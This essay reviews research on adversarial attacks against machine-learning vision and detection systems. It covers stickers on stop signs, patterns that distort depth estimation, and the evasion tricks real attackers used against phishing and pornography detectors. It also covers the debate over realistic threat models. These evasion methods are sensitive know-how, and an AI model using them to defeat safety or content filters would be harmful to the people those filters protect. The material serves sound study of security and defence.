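The strongest early objection was that the attacks targeted classifiers, which give a label to a whole image. A car's camera captures a whole street, so the car needs an object detector to find the sign first. An object detector draws boxes around things and labels each box.

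Lu and colleagues filmed adversarial stop signs outdoors in 2017 and found that they had little effect on a detector. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) summarizes their conclusion as being that adversarial examples are not a concern for object detection in a moving car, because conditions keep changing. OpenAI replied with a picture of a cat that stayed adversarial at many sizes and angles, though visible flaws showed that it had been altered.

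In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) then ran two standard detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the images and videos from the sticker experiment. Both detected the altered signs about as well as real ones.

Lu and colleagues thought cropping had made the classifiers easier to fool. Cutting an image tightly around the sign and resizing it removes most of the effect of distance and angle, so the attack had to work across a narrower range of views than a road provides. Detectors also place their boxes imprecisely, so the pattern's position within the box varies. And the classifiers used images of 32 by 32 pixels, whereas each prediction in YOLO draws on at least 64 by 64, so an attacker might need to change more pixels. Lu and colleagues claimed only that nobody had yet fooled a detector with a physical object,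 not that detectors were immune.

Within months, the sticker researchers had adapted their method to attack YOLO, and other groups also developed physical attacks on detectors. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) rebuilt three of these attacks and ran them against the detectors they were meant for. The success rates were 60.5%, 84.5% and 98.7%, compared with 63.5%, 60.5% and 98.8% in the original papers. Physical objects can therefore fool detectors as well as classifiers.

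The attacks' success still depends heavily on distance, as Lu's group had expected. In another outdoor test by Wang and colleagues, the adapted stickers hid a stop sign from a detector in all video frames at 25 to 30 metres, but in only 10% at 5 to 10 metres. A car may therefore detect the sign in several frames even when an attack works in most of them.

### Tests on commercial cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports what it calls the first successful physical attack on a commercial classification system. The study altered speed-limit signs without access to the car's model and consistently fooled its sign reader in real driving. Also in 2019, Tencent's Keen Security Lab, a Chinese research group, reported that small stickers on the road could make a Tesla's driver-assistance system steer towards the oncoming lane. Two later studies of sign recognition also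 fooled commercial cars, one an unnamed model and the other a Tesla, but they tried each attack only once.

Because one success on one car is weak evidence about cars in general, Wang and colleagues tested four 2023 and 2024 car models. They did not reveal which four, but chose them from a list of five: the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. They selected three attacks that had transferred between academic models in physical tests, made each one with two different substitute detectors, and placed the altered signs on the roof of a car park. The aim was to hide the sign, so an attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign to the driver at the right moment.

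| Car | Sign | Remembers signs | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stop | No | 0 of 6 |
| 2 | Stop | Yes | 2 of 6 |
| 2 | 25 mph limit | Yes | 0 of 6 |
| 3 | 25 mph limit | Yes | 0 of 6 |
| 4 | 25 mph limit | Yes | 0 of 6 |

Of the 30 combinations, 28 failed on all three runs and two succeeded on all three. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% for transfer between models in the original papers. Success against academic models was a poor guide to success against these products. The attack with the highest published transfer rate, 89.8%, did not work on any of the cars, while one of the two successes came from the attack with the lowest, 18.9%.

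### How a car's memory changes the outcome

Wang and colleagues traced part of the difference to the cars' memory of signs. They showed each stationary car a sign for one to three seconds, took it away, waited for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Cars 2, 3 and 4 still treated the sign as present and cleared it only after passing where it had been. Ordinary tracking software keeps an object in memory for no more than about three seconds.

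To hide a sign from such a car, an attacker has to prevent detection during the whole approach, because one clear look is enough. Faking a sign becomes easier, because the car has to be fooled only once. Wang and colleagues divided the approach into $m$ short periods, each long enough for the car to store a sign. If $h_j$ and $a_j$ are the chances that a hiding attack and a faking attack succeed in period $j$, then

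$$P_{\text{hide}} = \prod_{j=1}^{m} h_j \qquad\qquad P_{\text{fake}} = 1 - \prod_{j=1}^{m} (1 - a_j)$$

With five periods, a hiding attack that works 80% of the time in each has a 33% chance of success overall, while a faking attack that works 20% of the time in each has a 67% chance. This calculation treats the periods as independent, which probably exaggerates both effects, since a pattern that works in one period is likely to work in the next.

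Applying the hiding formula to the three hiding attacks on academic detectors lowered their average success rates from 56.8%, 87.1% and 47.5% to 6.6%, 45.1% and 5.2%, even though the attacker had full knowledge of the model. For the one attack assessed in both forms, the estimated success rate was 87.6% for faking a sign and 45.1% for hiding one. These estimates were calculated from outdoor tests of academic models. The study did not test fake signs on the four cars.

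Memory alone does not explain the results. None of the six attacks fooled Car 1, which had no such memory, and the only car that any attack fooled had one. A simpler explanation for Car 1 is that the attacks transferred poorly to an unfamiliar model.

The slow test speed may also have helped the cars that store detected signs. Wang and colleagues drove at 5 mph for safety, at which a car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres. At 30 mph it takes less than four seconds, which leaves fewer chances to detect and store the sign. By their formula, some of the failed attacks would have been more likely to succeed at normal speed.

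### Errors in distance

Some cars and robots also use a single camera and a neural network to judge how far away things are. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) reports that in earlier attacks on such systems, a printed patch on a vehicle caused average errors of more than 6 metres in real driving video, and patterns covering a vehicle caused errors of more than 10 metres. The paper proposes scratching the camera's lens instead, which limits the attack to one car, whereas a pattern left in the street exposes every car that passes.

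In *Projection-based Adversarial Attack using Physics-in-the-Loop Optimization for Monocular Depth Estimation*, Kusakabe, Hirose and colleagues (2025) avoided having to simulate views accurately. They projected light onto an object, checked the effect through the real camera and used the result to choose the next pattern. Parts of the object disappeared from the estimated scene.

Other systems use stereo cameras, two cameras side by side. Software finds the same point in both images and measures how far it has shifted between them. The nearer the object, the larger the shift:

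$$\text{distance} = \frac{\text{focal length} \times \text{gap between cameras}}{\text{shift}}$$

If two cameras are 0.2 metres apart and have a focal length of 1,000 pixels, an object 10 metres away shifts by 20 pixels between their images. If the object has stripes that repeat every 5 pixels, each stripe also matches its neighbours well at shifts of 15 and 25 pixels, which would put the object 13.3 or 8 metres away.

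In September 2026, researchers led by Sara Rampazzi at the University of Florida reported that they had exploited this ambiguity by projecting a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle (University of Florida, *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds*, 2026). The pattern made part of the vehicle appear closer to an autonomous vehicle's perception system than it was, enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. The team found the same weakness in several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models. The announcement gives no success rates or distance errors, so it does not show how reliably the attack works.

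A separate study, *DepthVanish* (2025), suggests that stripes are not always enough. A patch with a plainly repeated pattern barely changed the estimated distance, which was 7.1 metres for an object 7 metres away. The attack worked only after the researchers optimised the pattern's spacing.

### From a fooled product to harm

An error causes a crash only if the car acts on it and neither the driver nor another system corrects it in time. In the sign tests by Wang and colleagues, a successful attack removed a symbol from the driver's display, but the driver could still see the stickered stop sign itself. The danger is greater in a car that obeys signs automatically, although a vandal could also make the car miss a stop sign by knocking it over.

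*Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) reports a simulated collision caused by an adversarial attack. The researchers covered a virtual car with an adversarial pattern and placed it ahead of a vehicle running Baidu Apollo, an open-source self-driving system. The vehicle kept its speed and lane and hit the car from behind. The crash shows that a whole driving system can fail to recover from an error caused by such an attack, but because the traffic was simulated, it does not show how often this would happen on a road.

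Repeated patterns are also a safety problem for stereo cameras, because they could cause an accident without an attacker. Rampazzi's team warns that fences and other regularly spaced objects can produce the same distance errors, and that sudden braking would endanger the vehicles behind.

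## Is the small-change attack a realistic threat?

The glasses, patches and stickers in these physical experiments are easy to see. In July 2018 Gilmer and colleagues argued more generally against the small-perturbation setting, in which an attacker must start from a random input and change it only slightly. They accepted that people attack machine learning systems, but doubted that a real attacker would be restricted in this way. Well over fifty recent papers had tested defences under these restrictions, but Gilmer and colleagues knew of none that had analysed the likely attackers of a real system and tried to secure it. Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's five authors, had helped to establish the setting in 2014 and disagreed with the others on one important point.

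### Five kinds of attacker

Gilmer and colleagues classify attackers by whether they can choose their starting input and by what must be true of the input they submit. The table lists the five categories, from the most restricted attacker to the least restricted.

| Category | Starting point | Limit on the final input | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A random input | People cannot tell it from the original | None found |
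| Content-preserving perturbation | A random input | It keeps the original's content | Pirated stream of a boxing match |
| Non-suspicious input | Attacker's choice | It looks genuine to people | Disguise that gets a banned person past cameras and guards |
| Content-constrained input | Attacker's choice | It carries a certain message or function | Spam, malware |
| Unconstrained input | Attacker's choice | None | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

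A pirate who streams a pay-per-view boxing match has to get past software that compares the stream with the original broadcast. The pirate has to show that match, but can crop the picture, put a border round it or film it off a television screen. Viewers put up with this because they are watching for free.

A banned person's disguise has to get past guards who watch for covered faces and odd behaviour but don't know every banned person by sight. The disguise can therefore look like anyone, as long as it looks real, and a group of banned people can send whichever member is easiest to disguise. Spammers and malware authors can write the whole message or program themselves, provided it delivers the advertisement or does the damage. A thief alone with a stolen phone can show its camera anything.

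Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service where the attacker's change would have to be undetectable, and found none. Attackers often gain from being inconspicuous, because they can deny the attack more easily or repeat it for longer. But an attacker whose invisible change fails can usually make a visible one or start again from a different input, and the small-perturbation setting rules out both. The search covered the systems of 2018, and hiding the change from people does matter in some of the 2026 attacks on vision-language models described in a later section.

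Of the 2018 examples, the voice assistant perhaps comes closest to a realistic threat. An attacker could hide a command to unlock a door in a television advertisement, and researchers had already fooled a speech-recognition system with recordings that were 99% similar to the originals. But hiding the command matters only if somebody is listening, and an assistant that answers aloud reveals it anyway. Even when secrecy matters, a listener might find a short burst of noise no more suspicious than a slightly altered recording.

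Even if an attacker did need the change to be invisible, the usual norms would be a poor test of invisibility. Few people would notice that a photograph had moved sideways by one pixel. Yet in a picture of alternating black and white columns one pixel wide, that shift reverses the color of every pixel, which is the largest possible change under any norm. Most pictures change less, but the shift still counts as a large perturbation.

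### The usual stories

Gilmer and colleagues then examined five scenarios that researchers had used to show why small perturbations matter. For each one, they asked whether the attacker would really face the limits of the small-perturbation setting, and whether someone with the same goal would prefer a method that involves no machine learning.

In the most common scenario, someone alters a stop sign to make self-driving cars crash. This attacker can deface the sign as much as they like, cover it with a picture of another sign, put a bag over it or knock it down. Knocking it down works at every distance, in any light and against every model. Manufacturers have to prepare for missing signs anyway, because wind also blows them over. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, which Goodfellow co-wrote, also suggests that attackers may have little to gain financially from harming self-driving cars.

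Malware detectors face real attackers, but these attackers are not limited to small changes. Two of the defence papers assumed that the attacker takes a random malicious program and alters only a few of the features that the detector measures. Malware authors write their own programs and can change any amount of code as long as the result still works. Some already produce viruses that encrypt their harmful part and randomise the routine that decrypts it. The security researcher Nicholas Carlini (2021) likewise listed malware, in slides for a talk, as an area where norm-limited perturbations "don't matter".

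In the face-recognition scenario, an intruder impersonates an authorised person at a checkpoint by wearing patterned glasses like those of Sharif and colleagues. If a guard is present, the intruder must also fool the guard, who may compare the intruder's face with the photograph the system displays. A high-quality prosthetic disguise could fool both the guard and the camera, but the glasses fool only the camera. If nobody is watching, the intruder has no reason to make the disguise subtle.

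A driver who wants to avoid fines from traffic cameras has a better reason for subtlety, because an altered number plate must still look normal to the police. But people can review the camera's photographs, and anyone wrongly fined can go to court, so the main effect of fooling the software is that a person looks at the picture. Retractable covers, fake mud and clear sprays intended to overexpose the photograph could defeat the human reviewer as well.

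In the cheque story, a criminal alters a cheque so that a cash machine reads a larger amount than the one written on it. Criminals already commit cheque fraud without fooling any software. A bank teller who compared the transaction with the machine's picture of the cheque would notice the mismatch, and the bank would reverse the payment. A traditional forgery shows the larger amount in ink, so the picture matches the transaction.

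The objection that attackers need not be subtle applies only to the narrow sense of "adversarial example". It doesn't apply to spam and malware written from scratch, which Gilmer and colleagues regard as real and widespread threats. The objection that attackers have easier methods applies to visible stickers on a stop sign as well as invisible changes, since putting a bag over the sign is simpler than either. But this objection depends on circumstances that can change. If banks stopped having people look at cheques, for example, fooling the software would become more attractive.

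### The test set attack

An attacker who can choose the starting input may not need to alter it. In what Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack, the attacker submits ordinary inputs until the model gets one wrong. Every defence they surveyed was vulnerable because each had some test error.

Many of the defences also raised the test error, which makes the attack easier. The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained on adversarial examples gets 12.7% of unaltered images wrong, so an attacker who tries random images needs about eight on average to find an error. Against an undefended network with a test error of 5%, the average would be 20.

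Goodfellow (2019), in *A Research Agenda*, worked out what happens if the attacker then submits the same image over and over. If the test error is $r$, finding the first mistake takes $1/r$ tries on average. Over $m$ submissions, the share of errors is then about

$$\tilde{r} = \frac{m - 1/r}{m}$$

With a test error of 2% and 10,000 submissions, the attacker needs about 50 tries to find an input the model gets wrong, then causes errors on nearly all the rest, or 99.5% of the total. To keep the error rate under attack to 5%, the model would need a test error of about 1 in 10,000. Goodfellow suspects that this is impossible on many tasks because some of their inputs have no certain answer.

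The test set attack suits someone who will settle for any error, such as a troll trying to get any objectionable picture onto a social network. An attacker who wants one particular wrong label out of ten would need roughly ten times as many tries. The method is close to useless against a speech-recognition system, which can output any sentence. Like a spammer's reuse of one successful message, it also depends on the model staying the same and on nobody noticing the same image arriving thousands of times.

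Some people fool image classifiers for fun. Gilmer and colleagues collected examples from Twitter users who had fooled Not Hotdog, a phone app that decides whether a photograph shows a hot dog. The pictures that worked included a granola bar, a traffic cone and a dachshund in a hot-dog costume.

The test set attack is an argument against certain defences, but it does not make the threat look smaller, because it requires no gradients or expertise. It is also a borderline case under the broad definition, which allows an attacker to seek out a confusing input. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018) counts a photograph of an apple in a mesh bag as an adversarial example because he had looked for a strange setting that would fool the model.

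### Goodfellow's dissent

Gilmer and colleagues concluded that a defence which raises test error should be presumed to make a system less secure. They also argued that a model should be easier to attack if its errors fill a larger volume of the space of possible inputs. Goodfellow disagreed in a separate passage of the same paper. He argued that the volume of errors is usually irrelevant to security, which depends on whether an attacker can easily find errors and repeat them, and whether different models share them.

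The fast gradient sign method, for example, produces a single altered copy for any one image and limit on the size of the change. That copy takes up no volume among the possible images nearby, yet most undefended models are very likely to misclassify it, and the attacker can compute it directly.

Goodfellow would instead judge a defence by estimating how often the model will face an attack. The Goodfellow lecture of 2018 compares an undefended ImageNet model with one trained by adversarial logit pairing, a variant of adversarial training. The defended model is more accurate under attack and less accurate on ordinary images. Let $p$ be the share of inputs that are adversarial, $G$ the accuracy gained on those inputs and $L$ the accuracy lost on the others. The defence is worth having when

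$$pG > (1-p)L$$

In this comparison the two sides were equal at $p$ = 7.1%. The defence therefore gained about 13 percentage points of accuracy under attack for every point it lost on ordinary images. The calculation treats all errors as equally costly and assumes attackers use the method tested. A better attack would reduce $G$ and so raise the threshold.

In 2019 Goodfellow accepted that the test set attack is a serious problem but argued that lower test error would not solve it. A fixed model that makes even one mistake will repeat it whenever an attacker submits the same input, so the model would have to keep changing while in use.

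The same paper describes a case where a random starting point makes sense. Suppose a guard photographs everyone who enters a building, and an intruder whom the system rejects risks arrest, so the intruder cannot try hundreds of faces. The building's owner wants to know what share of people could pass as an authorised person by wearing the right glasses, and a test that starts from random faces measures this. If the attackers can buy the same system and practise on it at home, a low share only makes it harder for them to recruit someone with a suitable face. The measure is even less useful against people who spread fake images, because they can keep uploading images from anonymous accounts until one gets past the detector.

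### Attacks outside the limit

Gilmer and colleagues also tested how well a good defence against small changes works against an attacker with fewer restrictions. They took a handwritten-digit classifier that Mądry and colleagues had trained to withstand changes of up to 0.3 to any pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. Many researchers had tried to break it within that limit, and none had succeeded.

In the realistic case they had in mind, someone wants to get humiliating pictures of a particular person past a social network's filter. The pictures must clearly show that person but can otherwise look as odd as the attacker likes. For digits, they required that the altered image still clearly show the same digit.

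One of their attacks changed only the background around the digit. They counted a pixel as part of the digit if it lay within two steps, horizontally or vertically, of a pixel brighter than 0.7, and allowed any change to the rest. The classifier's accuracy fell to 0%. Another attack drew a line at a random angle across the image, without using the model's weights, design or training data. It found an error after a median of 6 queries. If every line had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be about 11%.

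These results do not refute Mądry and colleagues. As *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* points out, an attack outside a defence's stated limits is worth knowing about, but it does not break the defence. Training with a higher limit would not solve the problem either, because the altered backgrounds are so far from the originals, by every norm, that a limit high enough to include them would also include images of other digits.

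### The value of a toy problem

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy adopted the limit on the size of the change in 2014 because it made testing easy. To score a classifier on an altered image, a researcher has to know the right answer, and having people label every altered image is slow and expensive. If the change is small enough, the researcher can reuse the original image's label. Goodfellow therefore thinks the limit should be as large as possible without altering the right answer, so that the test covers as many inputs as possible. He calls it a misconception that the aim is to keep the change invisible.

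In a lecture, Goodfellow used handwritten digits to show why the max norm is better than the Euclidean norm for limiting the size of changes. The closest pair of different digits, a 4 and a 9, were only 2.83 apart by the Euclidean norm, while random noise of up to 0.3 per pixel moved a 4 by 4.8. A Euclidean limit wide enough to allow the noise would therefore also allow some 4s to become 9s. By the max norm, the noise measured 0.3 and the closest pair of different digits were 0.76 apart. The comparison left out 1s, many of which look like 7s. In the same lecture, Goodfellow called the small-perturbation setting a "toy game" for basic research and "not a current, applied security problem".

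A toy problem with a clear score makes false claims easier to expose. In the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini describes checking a defence from a leading security conference. The model was 92% accurate on ordinary images and, oddly, close to 100% accurate under the attack its developers had used. Carlini changed one character of the code so that the attack followed the gradient in the opposite direction, and accuracy fell to 5%.

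In *Position*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that research on language models suffers because it lacks an equally well-defined problem. They recommend that researchers state whether they are studying a real vulnerability or trying to advance scientific understanding, and that others judge the work accordingly. By that standard, much of the work Gilmer and colleagues criticised was reasonable basic research with the wrong justification.

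Supporters of the small-perturbation setting also argue that withstanding small changes is necessary for security, though not sufficient. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* concedes that the setting is "highly limited" but argues that a model which fails there will almost certainly fail in more realistic settings, since an attacker who can change a picture in any way that preserves its content can also change it slightly. But this argument assumes that the freer attacker knows as much about the model as the restricted one. An outsider with only a few queries may never find a change that works, as the failed attacks on commercial cars illustrate.

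Olsson (2019), in *Unsolved research problems vs. real-world threat models*, considers adversarial examples a serious concern but finds most explanations of why they are worrying "overly literal". Olsson treats small perturbations as a "proof of concept". They show for certain that classifiers make obvious mistakes, so a system is unsafe if its safety depends on the classifier never making one. Carlini similarly argues that nobody will carry out an attack that makes a model label a picture of a cat as guacamole, but that the example reveals a weakness common to all machine learning models.

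The criticism of the stop-sign and cheque stories does not apply to Olsson's argument, because the argument holds even if nobody prefers a subtle attack. However, it proves less than those stories were meant to prove. Companies often deploy malware detectors on the assumption that a determined attacker can beat them, so they learn nothing new from a proof that such a detector makes mistakes.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* gives a reason to search for such mistakes even where nobody expects an attack. Suppose a system fails once in a billion cases. A million random tests would have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault, but someone searching for it might find it quickly.

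In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018) proposed a contest to measure how well classifiers withstand a more realistic attack. Attackers could submit any picture that a panel of people unanimously recognised as a bird or a bicycle. Defenders would enter classifiers that could decline to answer difficult pictures but had to answer at least 80% of a set of ordinary ones correctly. A single confident mistake would defeat a classifier, and the first defender whose classifier survived for 90 days would win half the prize money.

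The organisers started with a warm-up that a program could score without human judges. It used three fixed attacks, two of which were small-perturbation attacks. One entry was 100% accurate against all three on the 80% of pictures that counted towards the score. The organisers then began preparing the full contest, but as of November 2025 the project page, *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, listed it as not yet launched.

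## What do real attackers do?

Four years after Gilmer and colleagues reasoned about what a sensible attacker would do, *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) examined what some attackers had done. Several of the researchers worked in industry, including one at Meta, and could describe commercial systems that outsiders rarely see. They concluded that attackers do get past machine learning systems, but mostly through guesswork and old techniques.

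In any such case, it matters whether the attacker fooled a learned model or some other kind of software, and whether they optimised the change, by computing it from a gradient or running an automated search. A spammer who misspells a word to get past a filter, for example, has fooled a learned model without optimising anything.

### Phishing pages

A phishing page imitates a genuine web page, such as a bank's login page, to collect passwords. Apruzzese and colleagues studied a security company's detector that identifies phishing pages by their appearance. It uses several image classifiers to recognise logos, compare layouts and find login forms. When its result for a page is uncertain, the detector sends the page to human analysts. It did this 9,174 times in July 2022 among the 40 most imitated web domains.

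Two of the researchers searched about 4,600 of these pages for possible adversarial examples, stopping when they had 100 candidates. The pages they rejected had confused the detector simply because they looked unlike its training data, such as when a company had a new logo. The table shows the tricks used in the 100 candidates. Some pages used more than one.

| Trick | Pages |
|---|---|
| Company name in an altered style | 25 |
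| Blurred logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| No company name | 16 |
| No logo | 13 |
| Different logo | 12 |
| Stretched logo | 11 |
| Duplicate forms or images | 10 |
| Patterned background | 8 |
| Disguised login wording, such as "Passwrd" | 6 |
| Masking | 3 |

Phishers have used tricks like these for decades to stop software from reading the text in a picture. The target here was a learned model, but there was no sign that anyone had optimised the changes.

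Apruzzese and colleagues concede that they can't be certain of this, because an optimised change can look just like a lucky guess, and the only sure way to tell them apart would be to ask the attacker. The sample is a bigger problem, because it contained only pages that had left the detector uncertain, and Biggio and colleagues had designed their 2013 attack to produce confident errors. A phishing page made that way would have passed as harmless and never reached the analysts. Apruzzese and colleagues also chose their candidates by eye, so they could have overlooked very small changes. The sample had only 100 pages. If 3% of evasive pages were optimised, a random sample that size would contain none about one time in 20.

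Phishers also lose some victims by using these crude tricks. In *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) asked 470 people to judge screenshots of genuine and fake pages. Half saw ordinary phishing pages and the other half saw altered ones, including some of the 100 pages from the detector study. People recognised those real evasive pages as fake more often than ordinary phishing pages. Everyone knew the test was about phishing, so they were probably more alert than usual.

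That gives phishers a reason to look for subtler methods, though not necessarily gradient-based ones. The researchers also altered phishing pages in four ways, all of which fooled a detector they had built. Added typos made people more suspicious, but pages with the other three changes deceived people about as well as unaltered phishing pages did. One of those three changes was a new background image, which alters far more of the page than a typo does.

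### Illicit advertising

A larger study looked at pictures that had already reached the public. Sellers of pornography, sex apps and gambling sites advertise on Chinese social networks by posting indecent pictures with a link, account name or QR code. The networks ban such pictures, so the sellers disguise them. The disguise can be obvious, as long as the picture still attracts customers.

For *Stealthy Porn* (2019), Yuan, Tang and colleagues collected 4,042,698 images from popular posts on Baidu Tieba, a forum, and Sina Weibo, a microblogging site. They built a program that finds the people in a picture and checks each one separately, so disguising the rest of the image is less likely to fool it. They ran the pictures it flagged through four existing detectors, from Google, Baidu, Yahoo and Clarifai, and kept the 4,353 that at least one detector had missed. In a test on 500 labelled images,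 91% of the pictures the program reported were disguised advertisements, and it found 85% of the disguised advertisements in the set.

| Disguise | Share of pictures |
|---|---|
| Added noise | 48.9% |
| Covering parts of the picture | 34.8% |
| Rotation | 24.9% |
| Blurring | 19.0% |
| Changed colours | 3.7% |
| Added texture | 3.0% |
| Semi-transparent overlay | 1.0% |

All four detectors missed 35.6% of the pictures. That figure overstates their weakness, because the researchers had already discarded every picture that all four caught. Still, simple changes work. When the researchers disguised ordinary pornographic pictures themselves, they found that turning a picture by 45 degrees hid it from Google's and Yahoo's detectors much better than turning it by 90, which a seller could discover in a few tries.

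The researchers also looked for pictures with almost invisible changes that got past all four detectors, and found none. To check that their program could have caught such pictures, they made 200 with a strong gradient-based attack on Yahoo's publicly available model. Yahoo's model missed all 200, but the researchers' program caught 196.

This is better evidence than the phishing study provides, because the search did not depend on the fooled detector flagging anything. If one in 1,000 of the disguised pictures had been optimised, there would be only about a 1% chance of finding none in a sample of 4,353. However, the search would have missed a picture that was optimised against one detector and failed against the other three. Someone who wants to post on Baidu's forum might use such a picture, because they have to fool only Baidu's detector.

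The pictures do support one part of the security case, the claim that an attacker can use the same error many times. Users posted one picture 4,171 times from 251 accounts. One campaign between April and July 2018 used 1,325 pictures, 1,238 of them variants of the same image. *Old Tricks, New Models* (2026) reports that simple image transformations still break AI-based content moderation.

### Tyres on bombers

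In 2023, satellite pictures showed tyres on the wings and bodies of Russian bombers at the Engels-2 air base, which Ukrainian drones had repeatedly attacked. The War Zone's *Russia Really Is Using Tires To Protect Its Bombers From Attack* suggested that the tyres would confuse missiles that recognise their targets by image matching. It suggested that new dark paint on Russian warships in the Black Sea had the same purpose.

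Schuyler Moore, chief technology officer of US Central Command, later supported this explanation, using the tyres as an example in a public discussion of military AI, according to The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024). Moore said that many computer vision models have trouble recognising a plane with tyres on its wings, and that retraining a model gains a military little if it takes six months and the enemy can put something else on the wings the next day.

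It is less clear that the Russians were trying to fool a learned model. The War Zone's *Russian Su-34 Strike-Fighter Seen Covered In Tires* names two possible targets, automatic target recognition and a system that compares the missile's view with stored images. The second does not need machine learning. Moore was speaking about computer vision in general and did not say the tyres had saved an aircraft. Nothing suggests anyone optimised the arrangement of the tyres.

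### Facebook's four layers

Apruzzese and colleagues explain part of the appeal of simple methods by describing how Facebook blocks spam. Researchers often picture a single classifier that looks at a post and either allows or blocks it. Facebook has four layers of defence, and a spammer has to get through all of them:

1. The automation layer looks for actions by bots and scripts.
2. The access layer looks for fake or stolen accounts.
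3. The activity layer looks for unusual behaviour, such as posting very fast.
4. The application layer examines the content itself, for example for nudity or hate speech.

The deep learning models that researchers usually attack are in the last of the four layers of spam filtering. If each layer independently stopped 80% of spam, only 0.16% of spam posts would get through all four. A spammer who could always fool the last layer would raise this to 0.8%, so more than 99% of the posts would still be blocked.

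The other layers also make it harder to learn about the classifier. An attack that trains a substitute model, like that of Papernot and colleagues, needs hundreds of queries. Facebook's first layer blocks rapid repeated queries, and its second looks for the fake accounts that an attacker might use to spread them out. A blocked spammer usually can't tell which layer blocked them and may get different responses to the same post, so the responses would make poor training data for a substitute.

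This defence works best against people who post in bulk. Each spam post earns little, so professional spammers have to send many, which makes them behave unlike ordinary users. The researchers accept that a patient person who posts rarely and imitates normal behaviour is harder to detect. Someone who wants to get one humiliating picture onto the site, as in the scenario Gilmer and colleagues considered, may have to fool only the last layer.

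### The cheapest method that works

Criminals who attack for money have to consider what each method costs. An optimised attack pays better than a crude one only if the extra income covers the extra cost:

$$N\,(p_o - p_c)\,v > C$$

Here $N$ is the number of attempts the attacker can make before the defender reacts, $p_o$ and $p_c$ are the success rates of the optimised and crude methods, $v$ is the income from each success, and $C$ is the extra cost of the optimised method. Suppose optimisation raises a spammer's success rate from 10% to 30%, each post that gets through earns one cent, and the software costs $5,000. The spammer would have to send 2.5 million posts to recover the cost.

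The same calculation can favour optimisation when a single success is valuable. If getting one malicious file into a company were worth $50,000, the same 20-percentage-point improvement in success rate would be worth $10,000 on the first attempt. The economic argument against optimisation is therefore much stronger for spam than for a targeted break-in.

Free attack software may save attackers little money. Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, argued in a 2022 exchange on Twitter that the expensive part, rather than the optimisation, is building a tool that produces many different working attacks with no obvious features in common. Berlin expected Sophos to block most published attacks within hours if someone used them on a large scale. Berlin also asked why the company should prioritise this threat when so many attacks of more common kinds already got past its detectors.

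Battista Biggio, whose group had published the 2013 attack on PDF detectors, replied that his research had never aimed to defeat a complete antivirus product. It showed that certain kinds of model were insecure, he said, and fixing them would make attacks harder. Apruzzese and colleagues think both sides had a point but were discussing different attackers. Sophos meant people who attack in bulk, whereas academic researchers often assume a more discreet attacker.

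Papers on attacks and defences in machine learning seldom examine costs closely. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 such papers published at the four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, and found that 27% never mentioned costs and only 20% included experiments on a real deployed system.

A detector's maker may also have little to lose when the detector fails. If criminals get ransomware past it and the victim pays, the victim bears the loss, and the contract usually protects the maker.

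### Two contests

Researchers often measure the effort a black-box attack takes by the number of queries it makes. A 2021 contest shows why that can mislead. The organisers gave contestants ten phishing pages and asked them to change each page's code so that it looked the same but got past seven detectors. Each detector returned a probability that the page was phishing, and the contestants had to bring it below 0.1. Four teams got every page past every detector, and the organisers ranked them by how few queries they had used.

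| Place | Queries | First submission | Last submission |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 320 | Day 31 | Day 42 |
| 2 | 343 | Day 31 | Day 41 |
| 3 | 608 | Day 5 | Day 12 |
| 4 | 9,982 | Day 17 | Day 42 |

The winning attack used the fewest queries, but it may not have taken the least human effort. Two scientists at the security company Kaspersky finished it on the last day of the contest, while one person finished the third-placed entry in 12 days. The fourth-placed team probably used an automated search that needed little human work. The finishing dates are only a rough guide to effort, because nobody recorded the hours worked.

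The scoring rules shaped these choices. The winners said they first considered copying the detectors with substitute models, which takes many queries, but changed their minds after seeing other teams' scores. Apruzzese and colleagues doubt some details of this account but agree that the public scoreboard encouraged teams to use fewer queries. Outside a contest, a criminal who can query a detector freely might prefer the automated method because it saves labour.

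In a 2020 contest, attackers had to get 50 malicious programs past a set of malware detectors without stopping the programs from working. The best detector entered by a contestant combined machine learning with a list of known malware and a check for repeated queries, and it stopped 77% of the programs submitted. But the winning attackers got all 50 past every detector without computing a gradient, mainly by hiding each program inside another one. The contestants were mostly security enthusiasts and researchers, so the results show which methods work but not which ones criminals choose.

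### A product examined from the inside

For *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020), Evtimov, Cui and colleagues, working at Microsoft, attacked deployed systems with millions of users. They had the unusual advantage of full access to the code and models. They also knew how to make adversarial examples, since Ivan Evtimov had helped to design the stop-sign stickers.

They nevertheless concluded that small changes to pixels were not a significant concern for deployed systems, and that much cruder attacks were more likely and just as hard to stop. Many of the weaknesses they found were in the ordinary code that combined the outputs of several models. For example, later models might rely on an earlier one to reject invalid inputs. If it let something through, the later models had to process data they were never designed for. Making each model more accurate would not have fixed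 this.

Even with full knowledge of a system, the researchers seldom succeeded on their first attempt, so they recommend cutting off anyone who submits several suspicious inputs. They also found that companies can be slow to replace a weak model because other software depends on its outputs. An attacker may therefore be able to exploit the same error repeatedly over a long period.

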